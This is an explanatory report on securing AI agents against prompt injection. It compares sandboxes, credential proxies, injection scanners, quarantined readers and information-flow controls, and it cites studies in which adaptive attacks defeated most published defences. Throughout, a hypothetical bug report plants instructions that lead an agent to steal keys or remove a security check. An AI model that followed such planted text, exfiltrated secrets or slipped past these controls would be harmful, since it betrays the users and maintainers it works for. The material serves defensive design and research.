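But agents often need credentials. If the maintainer's agent has to contact GitHub, for example, hiding the GitHub token would stop it from doing that. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the boundary that adds the token to the agent's requests. The agent can then use the account without seeing the token.

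Claude Code can do this for individual credentials by masking them:

1. Claude Code gives the sandboxed command a meaningless placeholder in place of the real token.
2. The command puts the placeholder in its request to GitHub.
3. The proxy decrypts the request, checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real token.
4. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it on.

If the command sends the placeholder anywhere else, the recipient gets a useless string. The maintainer should list the hosts that may receive the real token; otherwise the proxy will supply it to every host on the allowlist. Claude Code ignores masking instructions in a project's own files, so a stranger's repository can't control where the proxy sends a token.

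On a Mac, masking works for environment variables, which are named values that programs receive when they start, but not for files. Claude Code blocks access to a masked file instead. On Linux, the user can mask just part of a file by describing what the secret looks like. If the description matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the file readable by default. Anthropic advises blocking the whole file if the description might miss the secret.

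Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code keeps the GitHub token in a proxy outside the agent's virtual machine and gives the agent a more limited credential. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, before the proxy attaches the real token, it checks that the agent is pushing only to the branch set up for the task.

### Codex keeps commands offline

Codex also runs commands on the developer's machine, but its sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, the default mode lets the agent write only to the workspace and temporary folders and turns off network access for its commands. Codex uses Seatbelt on a Mac, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, and its own sandbox on Windows. The limits cover Codex's built-in file operations as well as the commands it starts.

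The command that tries to post the keys would fail because it has no network access. The agent could then ask for access, and the request would go to the maintainer or, if the maintainer has chosen this, to a second model. That model checks for data theft, destructive actions and searches for credentials, but it reviews only requests that need approval, so anything the sandbox permits goes ahead without review.

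A developer who turns on network access for commands should also turn on the proxy that limits destinations, because otherwise commands can connect to any outside address. Codex also has a separate web search tool, which works even when commands have no network access. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains rather than from live pages, so an attacker can't simply change a page and have the agent read the new version. A page in the index can still contain planted instructions, and OpenAI tells users to treat all results as untrusted.

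The two products also protect a project's Git folder differently. Claude Code blocks changes to the hooks and configuration but allows other changes, so a sandboxed command can make a commit. Codex makes the whole folder read-only, which protects the project's history from a hijacked agent but also prevents sandboxed commands from making commits.

According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, the local sandbox doesn't govern connectors to other services, MCP servers, browser and screen-control tools, or commands that someone has approved to run outside it. These all have their own controls. Codex always asks before using a connector or MCP tool that comes marked as destructive. This protects against correctly marked tools that the agent might misuse, but a malicious tool could come without the marking.

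When Codex runs in the cloud, a setup phase can use the network and the user's secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access before the agent starts, so a bug report that the agent reads later can't make it reveal them. A malicious package installed during setup could still reach the secrets while the network is on.

### Cowork's virtual machine

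Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's own computer. Its users are less likely to know shell commands, so Anthropic gave the agent a fixed boundary instead of relying on users to judge the commands. Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own Linux system, files and processes.

Cowork gives its virtual machine access to a folder the user chooses and a folder of Claude's settings. Code in the virtual machine can't see any other files on the computer. The user can make a folder read-only, allow all changes, or allow all changes except deletions. Credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine receives only a limited token for the session, which Anthropic can revoke without cancelling the user's own access.

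If the maintainer's key file were outside the chosen folder, the planted command would not find it. This is a stronger default than Claude Code's, where the command can read the keys and only the network rule stops it from sending them.

In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and a clever injection or a careless click can make that program grant an exception. The original version of Cowork ran the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine and had no such program, so nothing could grant an exception.

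Cowork's agent loop used to run inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork was useless. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host so that Claude could still answer the user and help fix the problem. Code that the agent writes still runs in the virtual machine, under its file and network controls, so Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to it could break them. Some needed to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as a database, and had to run on the host anyway.

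After these moves, the virtual machine contains only the code the agent runs. Suppose a company installs a local MCP server that can read its customer database. A planted instruction in a document could lead the model to query that server, and the virtual machine wouldn't stop the query. Anthropic treats local servers like any other software a user installs, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. Cowork can inspect a tool's results before the model reads them, but this check has the same limits as other content filters. A bug in the agent loop would now also affect a program on the host.

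| Product | On by default? | Where sandboxed commands can write | Network for sandboxed commands | What runs outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | No | Project and temporary folders, except protected files | Only hosts the user has allowed, in the ordinary mode | Built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers |
| Codex on the user's machine | Yes | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected folders | Off | Connectors, MCP servers, browser and screen control, approved exceptions |
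| Claude Cowork | Yes | Folders the user has shared, unless read-only | Only allowed hosts | Agent loop, local MCP servers |

### What sandboxing costs

Ordinary development tools often fail in a sandbox. In Claude Code's case, Anthropic lists these among others:

- Docker is incompatible with the sandbox.
- Most database clients can't connect even to an allowed host, because they don't use the proxy.
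- On a Mac, Git can't reach a remote repository over SSH, and some cloud tools can't verify encrypted connections.
- Merging code can fail if Git needs to replace a protected file.

Some of these problems have narrow fixes, such as using a different type of connection for Git. For others, the user has to let the tool run outside the sandbox with full access, which can expose more than it seems to. Docker Compose, for instance, starts containers according to a file in the project. If the maintainer exempts Docker Compose, the agent can edit that file inside the sandbox and then have Docker act on it outside.

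The sandbox may also fail to start. Recent versions of Ubuntu stop bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs until someone changes a system setting, and similar problems occur inside some containers. On Windows, Claude Code's sandbox runs only within the Windows Subsystem for Linux. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, which lets people keep working but means that a maintainer who has turned the sandbox on may not have one. An organisation that depends on the sandbox can set Claude Code to refuse to start without it. Codex is stricter on a Mac, where OpenAI says it will refuse to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy.

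Stronger isolation can make work slower. gVisor, for example, handles a container's system calls itself so that few of them reach the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic reports that pure calculation under gVisor runs at almost full speed, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. This may slow coding agents more than most programs, because building software and running tests can involve many small files. Virtual machines can still start quickly, and Firecracker, a lightweight type, can do so in under 125 milliseconds.

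A virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the company's own security staff. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software registers Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and can't monitor what happens inside it, so the company loses one way to notice when something goes wrong there. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

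### What a perfect sandbox still permits

Even if every limit works as designed, the agent can damage whatever it is allowed to change. A planted instruction could make it delete or quietly corrupt the project's files. Frequent commits make this damage easier to undo if the agent can't rewrite the history. An overlay filesystem stores the agent's changes in a separate layer so that the user can inspect them before accepting any. A read-only folder prevents the damage, but an agent fixing a bug needs to write somewhere.

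A sandboxed agent can still misuse anything it has been given. A sandboxed command can't steal a masked GitHub token, but it can use the token for anything the token permits, which may include deleting repositories. The agent can also send mail to the wrong person through an email connector without exposing any secrets. It can even send stolen data out through an allowed website, because an allowlist restricts where the agent connects but doesn't control what it sends.

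A sandbox also does not keep the user's files private from the company that runs the model. Anthropic notes that whatever Claude reads goes to that company with or without a sandbox.

Some of the agent's changes take effect only after they leave the sandbox. OpenAI warns that other people or tools may later run scripts and build files the agent wrote, without the sandbox's limits. Suppose the stranger's bug report persuades the agent to remove a security check as part of the fix, and doesn't mention keys. The agent edits one file in the workspace and runs the tests, all without network access. The maintainer then has to notice the missing check in review, before releasing the change to everyone who uses the library.

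## How can untrusted content be controlled before an agent reads it?

In the bug-report example, the trouble starts when the maintainer's agent fetches the stranger's text. At that point, developers can refuse the text because of its source, change it, mark it as untrusted, scan it for planted instructions, or have a model without tools read it and pass on a few fixed values. Refusing the text or using a model without tools keeps the stranger's words away from the agent. The other three methods let at least some of the words through and rely on a model to recognise or resist them.

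### Restricting the sources

A repository tool could show the agent only text from people who have permission to change the code. Because the tool would check the author's account, not the wording, a stranger couldn't get past it by rephrasing. If a stranger planted an instruction in a crash report, the agent would see neither the instruction nor the description of the crash. The maintainer could read the report and describe the bug to the agent in their own words, but that would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

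The tool has to check who wrote each piece of text. A trusted contributor's report may have strangers' comments underneath, and a tool that checks only who opened the report would pass those comments to the agent.

An allowlist of websites has a similar weakness, because one site can publish text by many people. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pages that a working browser agent had read over the previous year, and found 58,036 with instructions meant to redirect an agent. Their final collection covers twelve types of site, including news articles, forums and shared documents. They searched only pages that a classifier or text pattern had already flagged, so the study doesn't show how common injections are on the web. Codex's cached search index limits when an attacker can change a page, but it doesn't restrict who writes the pages.

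Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, consider limiting a coding agent to trusted documentation and code for sensitive tasks. They expect this to make the agent much less useful, and its security would still depend on which sources the developer trusts.

Even a private source can contain an attacker's words. After the internal test in which a prompt made Claude steal cloud credentials, Anthropic staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

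### Changing the text

A converter can remove anything a person wouldn't see, such as comments in the formatting code or characters that don't display, so the agent reads only what the maintainer could also read. This helps if someone reads the text, but in the example the maintainer read only the title, and the stranger's instruction was visible further down the report.

Another option is to summarise the text. Claude Code summarises web search results instead of putting the raw content into the context, which Anthropic says reduces the risk of injection. A summary usually loses the attacker's exact wording, which may have taken many attempts to find. But the model that writes the summary has to read the original, so the attacker can try to steer that model instead. Even an accurate summary of a bug report might list a planted instruction among the steps the reporter recommends.

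Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms and uses the summary to query a database or a doctor. An instruction in the patient's message can survive in the summary even after the message is deleted. They suggest also deleting the summary before the chatbot writes its answer, or replacing it with a form that has no free-text fields.

### Marking untrusted text

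In 2024, Hines and colleagues proposed "spotlighting", which uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest and tells the model which parts to focus on. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. For the bug report, the harness would mark where the stranger's text begins and ends, then repeat the request to fix the crash.

Some developers also train the model to keep instructions and data apart. Two such defences are StruQ and MetaSecAlign.

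These methods do well against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The published attack success rate for MetaSecAlign was 2%.

A marker can show where text came from, but the model still has to determine how to use it. The maintainer asked the agent to use the report, and a useful report may contain steps to follow. If the stranger presents reading the key file as a step needed to reproduce the crash, the model may treat that step as part of the maintainer's request, even though the text is marked as untrusted. One attack defeated sandwiching this way, by presenting the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's. Repeating the user's request didn't help because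 the model was already trying to fulfil it.

### Scanning tool results

A scanner is a classifier that checks each tool result before it enters the context. If it flags the bug report, the harness can withhold the report or ask the maintainer to review it. In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls go through proxies that can do this check. Anthropic says the classifier can be a small, fast model, and that results from any tool with network access need the same scrutiny as web pages. It accepts the delay the check causes because scanning afterwards would be too late to stop a theft.

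Scanning for injections is difficult mainly because legitimate text is full of instructions. Web pages tell people to click buttons, and bug reports tell developers to run commands. Chen and colleagues tested scanners on pairs of pages that were identical except for the injection. They also trained a small scanner, BrowseSafe-Guard. On HTML pages, it caught about 98% of injections and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, prompted as a scanner, caught about 97% but flagged 14.3% of clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4%.

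Half the pages in that test contained an injection, which is far more than most agents will meet. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 pages and ten contain an injection. At the measured rates, the results would be roughly these:

| Scanner | Injections caught, out of 10 | Clean pages flagged, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 9.8 | 135 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.7 | 1,431 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.0 | 403 |

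Even with the best scanner, a person reviewing the flagged pages would see about 14 false alarms for every real attack. That person may soon approve everything, as users did with permission prompts. Blocking every flagged page avoids this but also keeps the agent from reading some pages it needs.

BrowseSafe-Guard also had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. The collection itself favours scanners because of how its pages were selected. It included a live web page with an injection only if a classifier or a text pattern had flagged the page and at least four of six votes by three AI models then confirmed it. An injection that none of them recognised would be missing from the collection, and a careful attacker would try to write that kind.

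Scanners also missed more attacks of several types when the researchers converted pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, even though the planted text was unchanged. For three types, the share caught fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points. Scanning several versions of a page catches more attacks, although it would also add false alarms. One open model, GPT-OSS 20B, caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format and 87.7% when a flag in any of three formats counted.

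A separate scan can catch injections that the agent would follow, even if both use the same model. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that injection when asked only to look for one.

### When the attacker adapts

A real attacker can study a defence and revise the attack until it works. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences this way. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero.

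The researchers used three kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed a wording, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to succeed. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and when they tested scanners, the attack program had access to the scanner's confidence scores.

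Ten of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Result of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Over 95% succeeded |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | All succeeded |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% succeeded |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text with a classifier | Over 90% succeeded |
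| PIGuard | Scans text with a classifier | 71% succeeded |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76% succeeded, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text makes a model fail a secret test | The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks, and adapted attacks beat them 98% and 100% of the time.

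Many of the texts that got past the scanners resembled ordinary office procedures, so a scanner strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate text. Combining several scanners didn't solve the problem. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

The study shows that these defences can be broken, but the researchers deliberately left out how much effort it takes. They also tested the defences on different tasks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't prove that it is better than the others.

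Later work suggests that newer models are harder to attack but still not safe. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used groups of AI agents to attack seven models in 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 tries at each. Each attack aimed to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so a model couldn't pass the test simply by refusing to do damage. The attacks succeeded in 34 tasks against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, and in 90 to 99 tasks against each of the other six. The researchers had turned off the defences that Google runs outside its models, so the Gemini results measure only the models' own resistance.

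The attacker's strength made a large difference. Weaker Gemini models almost never beat Argon within 150 tries, but when Argon attacked itself, it succeeded in 13 of the 100 tasks within the same limit. A developer who had tested only with the weaker attackers would have thought the model nearly immune. A good test result can therefore go out of date when a better attacking model appears, even if the defence hasn't changed.

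*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when an automated attacker repeatedly prompted a model directly to make it disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on a model held for 247 to 277 rounds, then failed almost completely. A filter on the model's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks.

### The case for keeping filters

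Nasr and colleagues still consider scanners useful, though limited, because they are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attackers. In a 2026 reply to the study, Narisetty and colleagues distinguish between a defence that offers no guarantee and one that always fails. They also see value in filters and training as one layer among several.

Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection, most of which came from live websites, against seven agents with no scanner in front of them. The original texts succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When an automated attacker was allowed up to 64 attempts at each task, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the others. Most of the injections that agents encounter today may therefore be crude enough for a filter or a well-trained model to stop, but a determined attacker can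 do much better.

Filters can also be cheap. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $19 for the leading general models. If a scanner stops nine out of ten crude attacks, fewer reach the agent's other defences.

Multiplying the failure rates of two layers gives the combined rate only if the failures are independent. If the model follows 2% of injections and the scanner misses 10%, then 0.2% would succeed under that assumption. But an attacker can look for wording that defeats both, so the actual rate could be higher. A scanner would protect the maintainer from copied attacks, but much less from a stranger who first tests attacks against the same scanner.

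Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent, a different type of defence in which ordinary software outside the model checks each tool call against a set of rules. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and a single handwritten attack, so it is only weak evidence that such rules will withstand a strong attacker better than scanners do.

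### A reader without tools

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models. A privileged model plans the work and has the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes work between them and stores the quarantined model's answers under names such as VAR1. The privileged model can tell the software to show VAR1 to the user or send it to a tool, without reading its contents.

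This works well if the user only wants a summary of an email, but not for the bug report, because the privileged model would have to read the answer to work out what to fix. An unread answer can also do harm. If the reader is supposed to find an email address in a stranger's text, the stranger can choose the address, and the privileged model will send mail there without seeing it.

The privileged model can safely read some answers if the developer restricts their form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A planted instruction in one file could make an ordinary agent send other private files to an attacker. In the safer design, a separate reader checks whether each file is an invoice and returns only true or false. A malicious file may still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect the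 other files or change where the email goes.

The number of possible answers limits how much an attacker can control. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information:

- A Boolean, which is either true or false, carries 1 bit.
- A choice from a list of eight bug categories carries 3 bits.
- A text field of 200 letters and spaces carries about 951 bits.

If the model that reads untrusted content can output only a Boolean, an attacker who completely controls it can still choose only between two values. If it must pick from a fixed list, the attacker can choose an item but can't change its wording, because the developer wrote the list. If it can output free text, the attacker can choose both what to ask for and how to make the request persuasive.

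### Fixing a bug without reading the report

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, applied this idea to an agent that fixes bugs reported on GitHub. The quarantined side reads the report and explores a copy of the code. It can return only numbers, Booleans and choices from fixed lists. Applied to the stranger's report, the process would work like this:

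1. The quarantined agent picks a category for the bug and an expected size for the fix. It also lists suspicious places in the code, each with a file number, a first and last line, and a label such as "suspected source".
2. A planner that has never seen the report receives these values and a clean copy of the code, and writes three possible repair plans.
3. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
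4. The privileged agent receives the values and the chosen plan, and fixes the bug in another clean copy.

This design limits what a compromised model can pass on. Even if a planted instruction completely controlled the judge's decision, the judge could only choose among three plans written by a model that never saw the instruction.

The list of suspicious places allows more influence. With eight categories, three sizes of fix, four labels and 1,000 files of 1,000 lines each, there are about 48 billion ways to describe a single place, or roughly 35 bits. No developer could check them all, but each description only points to a range of lines in the code and attaches labels that the developer wrote.

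The limits have to be tight because a long enough list of numbers could encode a message that a model might decode. The researchers therefore restrict the length of lists. A developer should also restrict the range of each number, since one very large number could hold as much information as a long list.

Ordinary software has to enforce the format, because a hijacked reader may ignore a request to return only a number. The GitHub design uses a feature, offered by many model providers, that forces output to match a given structure. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler instead. The programmer declares the type of result a model call must produce, and the compiler rejects any model-written code that would produce another type. Neither method helps if the declared type is plain text, because a planted instruction is valid text.

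The quarantined agent in the GitHub design can run commands as well as read while it looks for the bug. The researchers ran it in an isolated container. Without such a sandbox, the stranger's instruction could cause damage before the agent returned a number.

Jacob and colleagues report that successful attacks fell to zero in this design and in two others, one for shopping and one for scheduling meetings. They tested the bug fixer on 180 real bug reports, each with an added instruction to create an unrelated file. This attack was simple, so the result mainly confirms that the format worked as intended. The design itself is stronger evidence, because it keeps the stranger's wording from reaching the privileged agent.

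### False answers and lost detail

A restricted answer can still be false, just as the fields taken from a CV can. The stranger's report could lead the reader to identify the lines that contain a security check as the source of the bug. The privileged agent would see no instruction from the stranger, but might weaken the check while trying to repair it. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from the attacks they consider. Their claim that the resulting code is safe therefore means only that no planted instruction reached the agent that wrote it, so the maintainer still has to review the change.

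Combining many answers can make a false one less harmful. In the shopping design, a reader gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent then uses the median of each score across all the reviews. If seven reviews have support scores of 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median is 8. Replacing one of the 9s with a malicious review that scores 0 lowers the median only to 7. An attacker who can post dozens of reviews could still move it much further. An agent reading a bug report has nothing to combine it with unless other users describe the same crash.

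The format also discards useful detail, such as a bug report's explanation of why an obvious fix won't work. The agent then has to work that out from the code or proceed without knowing it.

Developers may add a short text field to recover some of the detail. For agents that use unfamiliar code libraries, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a reader that returns a strictly formatted description of the library's functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They say an injection is unlikely to survive this, a weaker claim than they could make for a Boolean. Thirty characters is enough for a short command, and a description of many functions gives an attacker many such fields.

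### Connectors and sub-agents

Before a company connects an agent to GitHub, it can read the connector's source code, verify its signature and pin its version. As Anthropic's example of the poisoned file showed, these checks don't make the data safe, because even a connector that works perfectly will deliver a stranger's bug report exactly as written.

A connector that runs on someone else's server carries a further risk, because its operator can change its behavior after the company has approved it. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory and advises treating all others as untrusted. It suggests testing those first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious tool could do little harm.

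Similar misplaced trust can arise inside the system. Many agents hand parts of a job to sub-agents, which are separate model runs with their own contexts. The maintainer's agent might have a sub-agent summarise the bug report. A sub-agent that returns only a category and a line number works much like a quarantined reader. But if it returns free text, that text can repeat the planted instruction in different words, perhaps as a recommended next step.

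If a sub-agent's summary of a stranger's bug report repeats an instruction from the report, the main agent may be more likely to follow it than if it had read the report itself, because the text now seems to come from its own sub-agent. Anthropic warns that trusting a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results gives attackers a new way in. The harness should treat the summary as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text the sub-agent read. The same applies to saved notes. If the summary goes into the agent's long-term memory, the agent will load it again in future sessions, possibly with no indication that it came from a stranger's bug report.

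## Can an agent lose permissions once it has read something untrusted?

An agent can lose permissions partway through a task if ordinary software outside the model records what the agent has read and checks each tool call against that record. For example, the maintainer's agent could start with permission to post public comments and lose that permission when it opens the key file. The simplest rule applies to the whole agent, while finer rules track each piece of data or check each tool call against a list.

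### The Rule of Two

The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Google Chrome, have a "Rule of 2" that allows code handling data from the internet to have at most two of three risky features: untrustworthy input, a programming language that allows memory errors, and high privileges. For example, a parser for images from the internet has to run with few privileges if it is written in such a language.

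Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts this idea to agents and also draws on Willison's trifecta. Without supervision, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state, for instance by editing files or making payments, or communicate externally.

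An agent that needs all three must start a new session with an empty context, or a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions.

The maintainer's agent has all three, and the maintainer could remove any one of them. Without A, the agent would read only reports from known contributors. Without B, it would work on a copy of the public code, on a machine with no keys and no access to the real repository. Without C, it could read the report and propose a fix, but the maintainer would have to apply it. C includes making changes as well as sending messages, so the rule covers both sabotage and theft.

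A developer can also restrict a property without removing it. Meta describes a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details. The assistant asks the user to confirm every booking, and it opens only web addresses that trusted sources have returned. It can't open an address it has built itself, because that address could contain private data.

Meta also allows an agent to swap one property for another during a session. An agent could browse the web with no access to private data, then gain access to internal systems and permanently lose the ability to communicate externally. Any planted text would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out. To satisfy the rule, it would also have to lose the ability to change those systems.

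### Objections to the rule

If an agent needs all three properties, the rule depends on supervision. Evoke Security (2025), a security company, objects that asking for human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which somewhat supports this objection. Meta says that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve anything.

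An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. With A and C but not B, it could read a planted instruction and fill a public forum with spam. Meta's definition of B includes sensitive systems as well as private data, so a developer could avoid some of this harm by counting the forum as sensitive, but they would have to recognise in advance which systems matter. Meta says the rule doesn't address spam, an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers, and that developers still need to give each agent as few privileges as possible.

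The rule is also coarse, because it treats an agent that has read a stranger's entire report the same as one that has received only a yes or no from a quarantined reader. And it applies to one session at a time, so an agent can save a planted instruction to memory and read it back in a new session that seems to have no untrusted input.

### Labels that follow the data

A more precise approach is to label the data itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether the source is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read the data.

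When the agent combines two pieces of data, FIDES combines their labels. The result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

FIDES can't tell which parts of its context a model used to write something. It therefore gives the model's output the combined label of the entire context, much like Biba's low-water mark with a matching rule for secrecy. Before a tool runs, ordinary software can make two checks:

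- For a consequential action, such as changing code, the tool call and all its arguments must be trusted.
- For a tool that sends data out, everyone who will receive the data must have permission to read it.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) traces an attack much like the one on the maintainer through FIDES, which the company has added to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. With Microsoft's example settings, the bug report would have this effect:

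| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer asks for a fix | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | The agent starts work |
| The agent fetches the report | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| The fooled model opens the key file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| It tries to post the keys in a reply | None | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because the comment tool accepts only public data |
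| It tries to add a security hole | None | Untrusted, private | Blocked, because the writing tool refuses untrusted data |

The theft fails even though the planted instruction has completely fooled the model. It would also fail if the agent opened the key file before reading the report, because the context would already have the private label. The rule David C recommends would not prevent the theft in that case.

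However, as under Biba's low-water mark, the check that blocks the security hole also blocks the fix unless someone approves it. Microsoft acknowledges that the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the untrusted content.

### Keeping the label off the context

FIDES can avoid this by hiding data from the main model. If a tool result would make the context less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, as in Willison's two-model design. FIDES leaves other results visible, so the model sees more than it would if FIDES hid every result.

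A tool can have different rules for different arguments. For a tool that sends messages, a developer might require that the choice of recipient be trusted but let the message itself contain untrusted text. The agent could then forward a stranger's report to a colleague, but the report couldn't change who receives it.

If the main model needs information about a hidden report, it can query a quarantined model, which answers in a fixed format. FIDES adds that format to the answer's label. The developer can then refuse untrusted free text but let an untrusted yes or no influence a consequential action, because it carries only one bit. For the bug report, this could work like the type-restricted bug fixer described earlier, except that the main model chooses the queries during the task.

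Hiding data from the agent is more useful for some tasks than others. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turn out to contain. Summarising three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is data-independent, because a quarantined model can write the summary and the agent can send it without reading it. Doing everything on a to-do list isn't, because the agent has to read the list before it can choose its tools. Fixing a bug from a report is closer to the to-do list.

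Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in the benchmark, but with the policy checks off, every design they tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding mainly helps the agent complete tasks while they are on. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, the extra complexity reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

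### CaMeL makes the plan first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, plans the task before it reads anything untrusted. A privileged model writes a short program from the user's request. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. A quarantined model handles any untrusted text.

Suppose the maintainer asks the agent to fix the bug in report 214 and post a reply describing the change. The program might run like this:

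1. It fetches report 214. The number came from the maintainer, so the call can go ahead. The interpreter records that the text came from a stranger and that anyone may read it.
2. The quarantined model picks out the name of the faulty file. This may look like any other file name, but the interpreter records that it came from the stranger's report.
3. The program opens that file. A planted instruction could have made the quarantined model return the name of the key file instead. A policy could refuse any name outside the source folder. Without such a policy, the program would read the keys, and the interpreter would record that only the maintainer may see them.
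4. The quarantined model writes a repair from the report and the file. The repair inherits both sources and can be read only by people allowed to read both.
5. The program tries to save the repair. Part of it came from a stranger, so a strict policy would make the interpreter ask the maintainer first.
6. The program tries to post a reply that quotes the repair. If the file contained keys, the public may not read the repair, and the interpreter blocks the reply.

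The program has no step that sends anything to the stranger's address, and nothing in the report can add one. The stranger can only influence the values in steps the privileged model already planned.

This also makes the agent less flexible. The privileged model never reads the report, so it can't choose a different approach if the bug turns out to be unusual. In FIDES, the main model chooses its next action after each result, although some results may be hidden from it.

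According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended agent solved. No injections within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, which makes each task considerably more expensive.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaMeL configurations tested on a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, completed no tasks. AgentDyn's tasks are open-ended and change as the agent works, so they are harder to plan in advance. The evaluation was automated, so it may understate what CaMeL can do when a user is present to approve actions. Still, the 77% figure doesn't apply to every kind of work.

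### Progent checks each call against rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between the agent and its tools and checks the name and arguments of each call against a list of rules, without recording where data came from. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule mentions. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent an error message with the reason and a reminder of the user's task, so the agent can try something else.

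A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. For the maintainer's request, the rules might let the agent read report 214, change files in the source folder and run the tests. The planted instruction would fail because no rule allows the agent to open the key file or contact the stranger's address.

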